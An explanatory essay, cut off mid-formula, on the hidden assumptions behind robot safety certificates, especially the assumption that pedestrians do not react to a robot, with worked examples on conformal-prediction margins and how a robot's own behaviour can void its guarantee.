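# Disclosing and auditing the assumptions behind robot safety certificates

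## What a robot's safety certificate promises, and on what conditions

A robot safety certificate is a claim that a machine will not harm the people around it, and the claim holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a robot delivers medicines along a hospital corridor. It predicts where each person nearby will be over the next few seconds and keeps a margin around each predicted position. The designers set the size of that margin by filming people walking in corridors with no robot present, running the prediction software on the film and measuring how far off it was. The margin is therefore based on how people walk among other people, and the designers assume that they will walk the same way when a machine is rolling towards them.

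A condition like this is a modelling assumption, which is something the safety analysis takes as true about the robot, its surroundings or its data. The corridor example relies on the no-influence assumption, that the robot's actions do not change how other people, vehicles or robots behave. This may be a reasonable assumption in a basement passage where porters meet the robot forty times a shift, and a poor one by the main entrance. The designers need to disclose it to anyone who relies on the robot. Someone other than the designers also needs to carry out an assumption audit, checking whether the designers stated each assumption, whether evidence supports it and whether it still holds in use.

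### Two meanings of "certified"

Robotics researchers and product-safety engineers both talk about certificates, and they mean quite different things.

In research, a safety guarantee is usually a theorem that a robot stays safe, always or with a stated probability, if its assumptions hold. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees that a pedestrian will stay within a certain distance of a predicted path with at least a certain probability. These come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to set the size of a margin. Other researchers prove that a robot's control program can never reach a dangerous state. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes one such proof, by Mitsch and colleagues, for a ground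 robot steering among moving objects. Software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically.

In commerce and law, a certificate is a document stating that a product meets a standard or a law. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the trade, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Under the definition reproduced in *Certification*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, only an independent outside body can issue a certificate; a maker who vouches for its own product issues a declaration. To a hospital buying a robot, both documents are conformity certificates. According to a note to the ISO/IEC definitions, quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity conveys assurance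 but does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

A recent example is Tally, a Simbe robot that drives around shops scanning the shelves. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* reports that the testing company UL Solutions gave Tally what it called its first safety certification for a robot designed to operate in public environments. The evaluation included tests for fire and electric shock hazards and for safe autonomous mobility.

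A safety guarantee does not earn a robot a conformity certificate. A theorem about walking distances, for example, does not show that the battery is safe from fire. The guarantee may not even cover all of the robot's movement. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a formally verified component that monitors a robot and intervenes when something goes wrong, but acknowledges in its discussion that the guarantee applies mainly to the component's internal decisions rather than to the whole machine in operation.

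A signed certificate also doesn't imply that anyone has proved a safety theorem. A test house can sign the certificate after watching a robot brake for an obstacle on a hundred runs. The definition of a requirement leaves a further gap, because it covers only needs that somebody has stated. If no standard says how visitors are to behave when the robot approaches, the assessor has no requirement about it to check, and the robot can pass every test even though nobody has examined its designers' assumption about how visitors walk.

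### How a result about a model becomes a fact about a machine

Mathematicians prove things about models, and hospitals buy machines. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on machines that software controls through sensors and motors, describe an assumption as the "bridge" between what researchers have proved and what should hold for the deployed system. They write the relation down exactly. Let $m$ be the model and $x$ the materials that the designers fixed in advance, including the calibration data, the recorded behaviour that sets the size of the margins. Let $w$ be the real machine and $e$ the conditions it meets in use. All four together make up a configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$. Then:

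$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\land\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

The sign $\models$ means "satisfies". If the guarantee $\hat{G}$ holds in the model and the assumption $A$ is true, then the corresponding guarantee $G$ holds in the world. In the corridor example, $x$ is the film, $w$ is the robot the hospital bought, and $e$ is the corridor on a Tuesday afternoon, including visitors. $\hat{G}$ is the guarantee that 95% of the people on film, and people like them, end up inside the margin. $A$ is the assumption that the people in the corridor walk like the people on film.

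This assumption involves all four parts at once, so someone has to compare the film with the corridor to check it. Reading only the design file or watching only the corridor is not enough. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption can be either true or false. They excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could contradict them. Similarly, a robot manual that restricts use to "normal conditions" discloses nothing testable.

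If $A$ is false, the relation does not establish whether $G$ holds. The assumption is necessary for the argument that the robot is safe, although the survey's definition of an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee could wrongly suggest that it is necessary for safety itself. The robot may remain safe for reasons outside the argument, such as good brakes or visitors who step out of its way. But the hospital has lost its reason for expecting safety, and it may well not notice, because nothing in the corridor need look different.

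Field studies suggest what some of those other reasons are. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of two cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. The robots didn't collide with anyone, but travellers stopped for them, walked round them and shuffled a café queue apart to let one through. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), for which researchers walked alongside delivery robots in city streets, found that people consistently had to give way and that the robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. A clean record under such conditions is partly because pedestrians make way, and six hours is far too short to show much about rare collisions.

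Writing assumptions down is useful even if no accident has happened. As *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) argues, explicit assumptions about the human, the robot and the setting show the limits of a guarantee and help engineers design systems that degrade gracefully when an assumption fails. For example, a designer who has never written down the assumption that people keep walking has no particular reason to build a fallback for people who stop.

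### Distribution shift

A distribution describes how often each behaviour occurs in a population. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution recorded when the designers computed the guarantee and the one the robot meets in use. Such a shift has two sources, which an auditor needs to tell apart.

One reason a safety margin may not fit is a changed environment. *PeRoI* (Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings of how pedestrians respond to robots, filmed from above on a university plaza and a path between office buildings. Most of the people filmed were students and staff, and only a small percentage were from older age groups. A margin computed from those recordings might fit the campus well but a geriatric ward badly, and the robot's behaviour would not be the cause. The remedy is to film in the ward, which is tedious but straightforward.

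The other source is the robot itself. A policy-induced shift occurs when the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, changes how people behave. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car and a pedestrian. If the car accelerates aggressively, the pedestrian's decision to cross will change, so recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car do not represent people facing a fast one.

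Filming with a robot present doesn't entirely solve this. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) explain why. Engineers record interactions while the robot runs a controller that ignores prediction errors, then compute margins from the recordings and give them to the controller. The robot now drives differently and the others respond to the new driving, so the recordings no longer match the interactions the robot has. Recording again yields new margins, which change the driving again. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift, and say that most existing frameworks that use conformal prediction to set margins assume that the surrounding agents do not interact with the robot.

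In practice the two sources mix. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) points out that responses to a robot can differ between training and deployment, and also by person, place and hour. Recordings by Agrawal and colleagues support this for differences between people. They labelled 26.1% of the responses to a moving four-legged robot as avoidance and 8.0% as attraction (approaching the robot or turning towards it). The sample is small (260 tracks with a moving robot, against 15,461 with no robot), and an operator was driving the robot along a fixed path. Still, about a third of the responses were avoidance or attraction, which film of a plaza with no robot could not have captured.

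### The corridor in numbers

This invented example shows how much a guarantee can weaken. The hospital robot predicts where each person will be in two seconds. Around each predicted position it draws a prediction region, an area that should contain the person's true position with a stated probability. In this example, the region is a circle of radius 1 m. On the film, 95% of walkers end up inside their circle, a share called the coverage. People walk at a realistic 1.4 m/s (Agrawal and colleagues cite 1.3 to 1.5 m/s as typical), and the software expects them to keep walking.

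Now the robot goes into service, and one walker in five stops when it approaches. Someone who stops dead at the moment of the prediction ends up $2 \times 1.4 = 2.8$ m short of the predicted position, far outside the circle. Even a person who takes a full second to slow to a halt ends up 2.1 m short. Suppose that the other four walk exactly as people did on the film, and that the stoppers were otherwise no easier or harder to predict than anybody else. Coverage is then

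$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.76$$

or 76%, and that is the most it can be, since any change for the worse among the other four lowers it further. The designers promised one miss in twenty. The robot gets nearly one in four.

The misses are also concentrated in encounters where the robot is close, because its approach is what makes people stop. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a point 2 m ahead where a side corridor crosses, and a visitor is stepping onto its line of travel there. The prediction puts the visitor 2.8 m to the left in two seconds, with the near edge of the circle 1.8 m clear of the robot's line, so the planner keeps the robot going straight to pass behind the visitor. But the visitor sees the robot and stops, and the robot is now heading for a person standing where the planner expected free floor.

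If the robot had planned to pass in front of the pedestrian, the same stop would have given it more room. Santjoko and colleagues use this point to criticize methods that widen the margins after every surprise, since a pedestrian who yields contradicts the forecast but makes the situation safer. They also observe that policies trained on pedestrians who ignore the robot tend to preserve safety but are needlessly cautious. This is evidence that a false no-influence assumption can be harmless, but it is limited because the responsive pedestrians in their simulations follow a standard collision-avoidance rule and never approach the robot out of curiosity.

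The 24% is the share of people who end up outside their prediction region, up from 5% on the film, and not an accident rate. A real robot would probably update its prediction several times a second, detect that the visitor was standing still and brake. But braking relies on assumptions too. *Safe-ROS* notes that stopping does not always put a robot in a safe state, especially if it stops somewhere hazardous. In one airport clip that Brown and colleagues analyse, a cleaning robot stopped in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child, and they all stopped too, which the robot's programmers had presumably not planned for. After a few seconds the people started to walk round it. The robot then set off again into the mother's new path, and she had to pull her child along to get past in time.

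These studies can't establish whether one in five is a plausible number, so an auditor would have to count how often people stop in the corridor. Some passers-by in the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) did pause to watch a robot. But Agrawal and colleagues removed lingering and stationary tracks from their data as irrelevant to purposeful walking. That was sensible for their purposes, but it makes the recordings a poor guide to how often people stop.

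### Who relies on the certificate

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the robot rather than makes it. It uses the certificate to decide whether to buy the robot, and then in which corridors and at what hours to run it. Deployers have their own standard, ISO 31101 (ISO, 2023), which covers organisations that use robots to provide services among trained and untrained people, for example by carrying goods to patients. The deployer knows its corridors better than anyone but has usually not seen the film.

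The certifier decides whether to sign the certificate. For a hospital robot, it may judge the robot against ISO 13482, which covers hospital transport according to the testing company SGS. The second edition of that standard exists as a final draft, ISO's *Robotics*. A regulator decides whether robots of this type may be sold and used, and whether to withdraw them after an incident. ISO/IEC group regulators who act for consumers and the public with purchasers, because both have a user's interest in the product. An independent certifier must have no such interest.

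For an insurer deciding whether to cover the robot and at what price, a shared assumption matters more than any single machine. If five hundred robots have margins based on the same film, and visitors stop where the film shows them walking, all of the margins are wrong together, so the insurer can't treat the robots as five hundred separate risks.

Nurses, porters and cleaners decide when to trust the robot and when to step in. At the airport, the cleaning staff took over by hand when a robot got too close to people, and they preferred to send the robots out at night, when the gates were quieter. They worked out this limit on safe use themselves, but they could have learned it on the first day if the assumption behind it had been disclosed.

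Patients and visitors never see the certificate. They decide in about a second whether to keep walking, step aside or stop, and the no-influence assumption is that the robot does not affect this decision.

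## A crowd planner that assumes pedestrians ignore the robot

The no-influence assumption is easiest to examine where researchers have stated it as a formal condition of a safety guarantee. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) did this in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* for a planner that steers robots and self-driving cars among pedestrians. They proved that, under this assumption, the planner keeps a vehicle clear of pedestrians for a whole trip with a probability at least as high as the user chooses, such as 95%. They revised the paper in June 2023 and made the assumption more prominent.

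Like the hospital robot in the corridor, the planner keeps a margin around each predicted position. Earlier planners could guarantee a probability of safety only under strong assumptions, for example that people's movements follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Lindemann and colleagues' proof needs no such assumption and works with any prediction software, including neural networks whose errors nobody can describe with a formula. This advance explains why others have built on the method.

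### From prediction errors to a safety margin

The designers train a predictor on some recordings of pedestrians and set others aside as calibration data. Lindemann and colleagues used a social LSTM as the predictor, a neural network that predicts several people's paths together and accounts for how the people affect one another. The designers then run the predictor on each calibration recording and measure the distance between the predicted position and the person's actual position. This distance is the recording's error score.

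They then sort the scores and take one near the top of the list as the radius of the prediction region. With $K$ calibration recordings and an allowed failure probability $\bar{\delta}$ for a single prediction, the radius $C$ is the $p$-th smallest score, where

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\bar{\delta}) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. In the first experiment there were 2,000 calibration recordings, and the designers allowed a 5% chance of failure over a trip of 20 time steps. Dividing the 5% equally gives each step 0.25%, so

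$$p = \lceil 2001 \times 0.9975 \rceil = \lceil 1995.9975 \rceil = 1996.$$

The radius is the 1,996th smallest error, which is also the fifth largest. Only four recordings in 2,000 can have a larger one.

Dividing the 5% among the steps is valid because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances (Boole's inequality). This tends to make the regions wider than necessary, because a person who is hard to predict at one step is often hard to predict at the next, and the sum counts both misses.

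A simple argument about ranks justifies the formula. If the new pedestrian is no different in kind from the 2,000 recorded ones, the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,001 errors. The chance that it is among the smallest 1,996 is therefore 1996/2001, just over 99.75%. The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them, including the new one, leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the full proof in their survey of the method, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, and add that under mild conditions the true probability exceeds the target by at most $1/(K+1)$, here 0.05 percentage points.

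The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, because a bad one makes large errors on the calibration data and so gets wide regions. But the designers need at least 399 recordings for an allowance of 0.25%. With fewer, the required score would be larger than any they have, and the radius would be infinite. The promised probability is also an average over everyone the robot might meet. Even with a 95% guarantee, the probability can be much lower for people who seldom appear in the recordings, such as people on crutches.

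The method can handle even people who stop suddenly, provided that some of them do so in the recordings. In the corridor example, such a person ends up 2.8 m from the predicted position. If five of the 2,000 recordings included such a stop, the fifth largest error would be at least 2.8 m and the region would be wide enough. The region can be too small when people stop for the robot but the recordings don't include this behavior.

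The last part of the method is the controller. It uses model predictive control, which means that at every step it works out the best series of moves for the next few seconds, makes the first move, looks again and replans. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people. If $x$ is its planned position and $\hat{y}$ a person's predicted position, the controller accepts only plans with

$$\|x - \hat{y}\| \ge 0.5 + C.$$

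If the person's true position $y$ is within $C$ of the prediction, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x - y\| \ge \|x - \hat{y}\| - \|y - \hat{y}\| \ge 0.5,$$

and the robot is far enough away. Since the controller replans at every step, the proof needs this only for the prediction one step ahead.

### Where the proof needs the assumption

In the revised version, Assumption 1 is that the robot's control inputs and resulting path do not change the probability distribution of the pedestrians' paths. This is slightly weaker than assuming that people ignore the robot altogether. People may react to a machine's presence, as long as they react the same way in the calibration recordings and the reaction doesn't depend on where the robot goes.

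The triangle inequality and Boole's inequality hold however people behave. The proof needs Assumption 1 where it treats the new pedestrian's error as exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the robot's path changes how people walk, the new error comes from a different distribution. It may then be far more likely to land at the top of the list, and the proof can no longer justify the figure of 1996/2001, on which every later line depends.

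The first version stated the assumption that pedestrians ignore the robot only in a remark. Its numbered assumption was about the supply of recordings, and its theorem about plans fixed in advance didn't mention the robot's influence. The revised theorems list the assumption among their conditions as Assumption 1, so someone who reads only the theorems can now find it. The mathematics is the same.

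An auditor would want some of the theorem's other conditions on the same list. The robot has to move as its equations predict and observe where everyone currently is, and the controller has to find an acceptable plan at every step. In the car experiment described below, the simulated car did not quite match the equations. Lindemann and colleagues therefore added slack variables, which let the controller reduce the margin when it can't maintain it in full. They disclose this, but strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover runs that use the slack.

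### What the tests could detect

Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in two simulations. The first had a mobile robot among pedestrians whose paths came from ORCA, a program in which simulated walkers steer round one another. The pedestrians stayed inside their prediction regions throughout 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%.

The second simulation, run in the driving simulator CARLA, placed a car at an intersection with four pedestrians who walked at random speeds between random points. The researchers collected 2,600 trajectories and used 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car broke the safety constraint in one of the 100 test runs. The one-step prediction regions held 99.985% of the time, above the theoretical minimum of 99.83%.

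These results agree with the theorem, but they could not have revealed a failure of Assumption 1, because the pedestrians were almost certainly replayed recordings, and a pedestrian on a recorded path can't slow down for a car. Lindemann and colleagues never use the word "replay", but they describe collecting the trajectories, setting some aside for testing and then running the controller on those. Even if the simulator had generated new pedestrians for each run, their behaviour as described includes no response to traffic.

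The figure of 498 in 500 comes from comparing predictions with recorded positions, and no robot was involved. The test and calibration trajectories came from the same simulator, so they were exchangeable by construction. The experiment is a useful check on the software and on how cautious the margins are, but it provides no evidence about people near robots. The set-up is also slightly odd, because the ORCA walkers avoid one another in ways the neural network can learn, but none of them avoid the robot.

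The car experiment has a smaller gap. Each run lasted 60 steps, but the designers spread the 5% allowance over only 30 because calibration data were limited. Over all 60 steps, the same regions would guarantee only a failure probability of at most 10%. The one violation in 100 runs is well below both figures.

To test the assumption, the researchers would have had to let the pedestrians respond to the vehicle and then measure coverage again. A later study of a car and a pedestrian did this, and coverage collapsed.

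### Disclosure in the body and in the abstract

Lindemann and colleagues state the assumption, defend it and return to it in a remark after the main theorem. There they acknowledge ignoring the possibility that the robot changes people's paths, for instance by getting too close. They also suggest a partial remedy, robust conformal prediction, which widens the regions to cover every distribution within a set distance of the recorded one, though someone would still have to decide how large a distance is enough.

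The abstract is less helpful. It describes the method as "making no assumptions on the underlying trajectory-generating distribution". To a statistician, this is a standard and accurate claim that the distribution may have any form, even one that is lopsided, has several peaks or follows no known formula. It does not mean that the distribution stays the same when the robot starts to move. But a hospital's purchasing manager could easily think it means the guarantee holds however people behave. The abstract also names only one assumption, that recordings are available, and calls it reasonable, so a reader may well conclude that there are no others.

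The wording is even stronger in the conclusion, where the results are said to hold "without making assumptions on the predictor or the environment". This is an overstatement even on a charitable reading, because the pedestrians are the environment and the theorem assumes they don't respond to the robot. Adding "provided that the robot does not change how pedestrians move" would have fixed both passages.

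Two months after the first version, several of the same researchers described the planner's assumption much more bluntly. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) say that the earlier planner assumes no interaction between the robot and the people around it, although a pedestrian may halt if a robot comes too close. Their method adjusts the margins during use and guarantees average coverage over time. They tested it on a drone avoiding a frisbee, so the test did not include an obstacle that reacts to the robot.

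The assumption then became a convention. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, fixed a different weakness of the 2022 planner by ensuring that the controller can always find an acceptable plan. They kept the no-influence assumption, arguing that it approximately holds in many applications and is standard in earlier work. They cite two earlier works for this, one of which is the 2022 planner. The original justification there was narrower, claiming only that the assumption approximately holds when the system acts conservatively. An auditor who followed the citation back would find that qualification and an argument for the assumption, but no measurement of how people respond.

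### The case for the assumption

The argument is still reasonable. If a robot drives cautiously and takes socially acceptable paths, pedestrians have little reason to change their behavior. A hospital robot that keeps to the wall and slows down well before it meets anyone may barely affect how people walk, and recordings made without the robot may then be good enough.

The alternatives also have serious problems. An interactive planner predicts people's paths and chooses its own at the same time, to account for how each affects the other. This requires a model of how people would respond to every move the robot might make. Lindemann and colleagues consider such models difficult to build, and say that existing interactive planners fail to provide quantifiable safety guarantees. A guarantee with a known gap may well be better than no guarantee, but it helps the hospital only if somebody tells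 the hospital about the gap.

A designer could instead make the margins wide enough for any reaction. This leads to the freezing robot problem, in which people's movements are so uncertain that the robot finds no acceptable move and stands still. Suppose a visitor is walking half a metre from one wall of a corridor 3 m wide. With a region of radius 1 m and a clearance of 0.5 m, the robot must stay 1.5 m from the visitor's predicted position and has room to pass. To allow for a visitor who stops suddenly, the radius has to be 2.8 m. The required distance is then 3.3 m, which is more than the corridor's width, so the robot can't pass. It has to wait until the corridor is empty, which may take a long time in a busy hospital.

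Similarly, in the car experiment, a controller that planned the entire 30-second trip in advance had no acceptable plan because the regions for distant moments were too large. Replanning helps because predictions a step or two ahead are more accurate. But Lindemann and colleagues describe freezing as a difficulty for planners that leave out interaction, as theirs does, and they mention modelling interaction as one way to avoid it. So although freezing is a good argument against worst-case margins, it is a poor reason not to study how people react.

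The weakest point in the defence is that nothing forces the robot to be conservative. The controller must respect the margins, and within them it minimises whatever cost the designer has chosen. The cost in the first experiment discourages high speeds, but the theorem would apply equally to one that rewards early arrival. Researchers in this field also try to make planners less conservative, for good practical reasons. Lindemann and colleagues report that replanning cut the average cost of a trip from 414 to 367.1 and gave a more direct path, and Stamouli and colleagues report tighter prediction regions. Improvements like these tend to bring robots closer to people, where the assumption is least plausible.

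It also matters how approximate "approximately" can be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of trips on which the robot changes what somebody does. In the worst case, every one of those people leaves the prediction region, so the chance of failure is at most

$$\delta + \varepsilon.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, an $\varepsilon$ of 5% is enough to double the failure rate that the guarantee allows. At a single step the allowance is 0.25%, or one miss in 400, so one additional miss in 400 doubles it. This is a pessimistic bound, because many people who react will stay inside their regions or move further from the robot. Still, an influence that looks negligible to someone watching the corridor may significantly weaken the guarantee.

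### How people respond to a robot crossing their path

Experiments on people's reactions give some idea of how large $\varepsilon$ might be. Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016), in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, asked seven volunteers to walk across a gymnasium through a gap between two high walls. Beyond the gap, a 1.42 m tall, 25 kg robot crossed their path in a straight line at 1.4 m/s, never reacting to them. The researchers timed the robot's start so that most encounters would be close, with the robot due at the crossing point within 0.6 s of the walker.

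Motion-capture cameras tracked the walker and the robot, and from their positions the researchers calculated how closely they would pass if neither changed speed or direction. The robot never did, so any change in this distance came from the walker. The walkers let the robot go first in 139 of the 243 trials. In 70 trials (29%), a walker who had been on course to pass first gave way instead. No walker who had been on course to pass second went first. Among the walkers who switched, the median passing distance went from 0.29 m in front of the robot to 0.58 m behind it.

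People treat each other differently from how they treat the robot. Vassallo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, when two walkers are still 2.5 m from the crossing point, one can predict with 95% confidence who will cross first. A predictor trained on footage of people walking among other people could learn this regularity and then get the order wrong in many of the encounters with the robot. By the bound above, an $\varepsilon$ of 29% would reduce a 95% guarantee to 66% at best. Yet the walkers avoided the robot every time. The no-influence assumption was false in that gymnasium, but nobody got hurt, because people reacted to the robot by taking more care.

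This isn't a fair test of the defence, however, since a machine that drives at walking speed on a near-collision course and never gives way is hardly conservative. The defence gets better support from another result of the same trials, in which walkers due to pass in front of the robot with more than about 1 m to spare made little or no adjustment. This suggests a more checkable assumption, that people don't alter their paths as long as the robot's planned path leaves them at least a metre. The planner doesn't require that clearance, but a designer could add the requirement. Seven people, six of them men and most in their twenties, are far too few to establish the right distance for a hospital.

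How the robot avoids people also seems to matter. A 2018 follow-up, *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, tested a robot programmed to copy the way people avoid each other, and walkers behaved much as they do with another person. This makes film of people walking among other people a better guide to how they behave around such a robot. The result doesn't show that the robot has no influence, because people also adjust their paths when they meet another person.

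In the virtual reality experiment in *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (Sakamoto and Takeuchi, 2026), participants wore a headset and walked on a treadmill between poles, passing close to a simulated robot that was trying to hand out objects. A "consideration" setting determined how quickly the robot gave up its approach when a person didn't seem interested. The robot hindered people on their way to a pole at a low setting but not at a higher one. The experiment shows that a change in the robot's policy can change how people move, which Assumption 1 rules out. A defender of the planner can fairly cite the result at the higher setting as evidence that a polite robot doesn't affect people's paths. But the assumption is then true, at most, of a particular robot driving in a particular way, and a software update that alters the driving can make it false.

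People's reactions may also change as they get used to robots. Vassallo and colleagues suggest that their walkers gave way because they didn't know how the robot was controlled, had little experience of such machines and thought a collision would hurt. A porter who has met the robot many times may be much less cautious than a first-time visitor, so people in the same corridor could react differently in the robot's second year than in its first week.

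Instructions to participants can also limit what a study can show. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten male volunteers with an average age of 22.9 walked towards a robot in a corridor about 3.2 m wide. The researchers wanted to study how a robot and a person avoid each other, so they told the volunteers to react to the robot as they would to a bicycle on a sidewalk. The design suits that purpose, but it can't show how often people react without being asked. The campus recordings by Agrawal and colleagues are better on this point, but nobody knows how many of the people who avoided or approached the robot there would have left a prediction region.

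None of these experiments used the 2022 planner. To test its guarantee, someone would have to run it among people who have had no instructions and count the trips on which anyone leaves a prediction region. Supporting a figure of 95% at the usual 95% confidence level would take at least 59 independent trips, even if no one ever left a region. A hospital robot could probably make that many in a week.

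## An experiment in which the planner's own behaviour voids its guarantee

In a study published in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it. With a fixed safety margin, the pedestrian left the prediction region in almost every run. One of the four researchers, Lars Lindemann, was first author of the 2022 crowd planner paper, so the simulation is partly a test of his own earlier no-influence assumption. The team also proposes a rule for adjusting the margin that restores the guarantee without that assumption, though it requires several others.

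### The loop between margin and behaviour

Binny and Dixit pointed out that each new margin changes how the robot drives, which changes the behaviour that the margin has to cover. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this loop a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

An invented example shows how the loop can go wrong. Suppose the hospital robot crosses the entrance hall, and visitors react less the more room it leaves them. If the robot drives with a margin of radius $r$, let the radius that would actually cover the target share of visitors be

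$$T(r) = 1.5 - 0.5\,r \quad \text{(in metres)}.$$

The hospital starts with a cautious radius of 2.4 m. The robot stays far from everyone, visitors hardly notice it, and the recordings show that 0.3 m would have been enough. An engineer who trusts the recordings sets the radius to 0.3 m. The robot now passes close to people, they dodge, and the radius it needs is 1.35 m. The engineer records again and sets the radius to 1.35 m, which turns out to be more than the robot needs. As the engineer repeats the process, the values swing back and forth and settle at 1 m, where the radius in use equals the radius needed.

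Before then, the robot drove for one whole round of recording with less than a quarter of the margin it needed. The recordings used to set the 0.3 m margin were accurate, but they showed visitors near a robot that drove differently. If visitors reacted strongly enough (a slope steeper than −1 in the formula), the swings would grow instead of settling.

### The car and the pedestrian

In the simulation, the car plans 50 steps of 0.1 s each and then follows the plan without changing it. The pedestrian walks in a straight line at a speed of 0.5, and the car's presence adds a velocity directly away from the car, with a speed of $1/(1+d^2)$ at distance $d$. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues state no units here, but metres and seconds are the natural reading. The added speed equals the pedestrian's walking speed at 1 m from the car and falls to 0.1 m/s at 3 m.

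The researchers deliberately leave the push out of the predictor, so it predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line. The car must stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, so its plan must stay at least $0.8 + r$ from the predicted position. The target is for the pedestrian to stay within $r$ of the prediction for the entire trip in at least 90% of runs. The researchers group the runs into episodes of 1,000, use one policy per episode, and compare five rules for setting the margin $r$.

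Two of the rules calibrate only once. One uses recordings with no interaction, as the 2022 planner does, and the other uses recordings from the first episode, when the car was still following a cautious plan. Both give a radius of about 0.54 m, and coverage falls to nearly zero. The second rule fails even though its recordings included a pedestrian reacting to the car, because the car kept its distance in that episode. When the margin shrank, the car came closer and the pedestrian moved further than before. An auditor therefore has to ask both whether the robot was present when the designers made their recordings and how it was driving.

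Another rule recalibrates after every episode and uses the result as the margin for the next one. Its coverage drops to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovers once the margin stops changing. The last two rules, both versions of the researchers' correction, start with a wide margin, settle near 0.78 m and keep coverage at the target throughout.

The simulated pedestrians all follow the same formula and differ only by a little random noise, which is probably why 24 cm of margin makes the difference between almost no coverage and 90%. Their errors are similar in size, so a margin slightly too small covers almost no one. Real people differ much more. In the corridor example, where one visitor in five stopped, coverage fell to 76%. A gradual loss of this kind is probably more typical of a hospital than a collapse to zero, and it would be harder to notice.

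Trips were more efficient with the fixed margins than with the corrected rule because the car could take a more direct path. A buyer who compared the systems on efficiency alone would prefer the ones whose guarantee had failed.

### Leaving the region and being hit

A pedestrian who leaves the prediction region isn't necessarily in danger, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also measure the share of runs in which the car always stays at least 0.8 m away. Under the corrected rule, this share also meets the 90% target. When they discuss the fixed margins, they mention the loss of region coverage but not collisions. The experiment therefore shows that the guarantee no longer holds with fixed margins, but it isn't evidence that those margins lead to accidents.

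Whether a pedestrian outside the predicted region is too close to the car depends on which way they moved. With a radius of 0.54 m, the car may pass 1.34 m from the predicted position. A pedestrian 0.7 m from that position, and so outside the region, would be 2.04 m from the car if they had moved directly away from it, but only 0.64 m if they had moved directly towards it, which is closer than the rule allows. The push in the simulation always points away from the car, so most misses probably add distance. In the campus recordings by Agrawal and colleagues, however, 8.0% of responses were attraction. Reversing the push for some pedestrians would be an easy and useful addition to the experiment.

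Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that predict one another's paths and steer to avoid each other. With three vehicles and a margin calibrated once, the true position fell outside the margin around the predicted position in 40.40% of predictions, although the guaranteed maximum was 10%. The vehicles collided in only 2.33% of those runs, compared with 35.17% when they used no margins.

With two vehicles, the same method erred in the opposite direction and was too cautious. Only 0.30% of positions fell outside the region, when 15% were allowed. There were no collisions, but the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and the one with the margin completed 90.5% of its trips. Recalibrating in rounds raised this to 96.5%, with a collision rate of 0.5%. The single calibration was probably too pessimistic because its recordings came from vehicles without margins, which collided in 43% of runs and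 must often have swerved at close range. Once one vehicle kept its distance, the other became easier to predict. A policy-induced shift can therefore make a certificate too cautious or too optimistic, and it would be hard to guess which without measuring.

Replanning also helps explain why lost coverage does not always lead to collisions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, compared a controller that commits to its first plan with one that replans at every step. The replanning controller had fewer collisions even when its coverage deteriorated, because it could react to people who had left their regions. The car in the pedestrian experiment lacked this protection. If a robot has it, a clean accident record is only weak evidence that the assumption behind the robot's margins is true.

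### Recalibrate, then allow for the next change

To make the correction, the designers calibrate under the robot's current policy and then add the largest change in people's behaviour that the next policy could cause.

For the first part, they run the current policy $n$ times and sort the prediction errors, as the 2022 method does, but they take a stricter place in the list. With an allowed failure rate $\alpha$ of 10% and a 5% chance $\delta$ that the batch of recordings is misleading, they replace $\alpha$ by

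$$\bar{\alpha} = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

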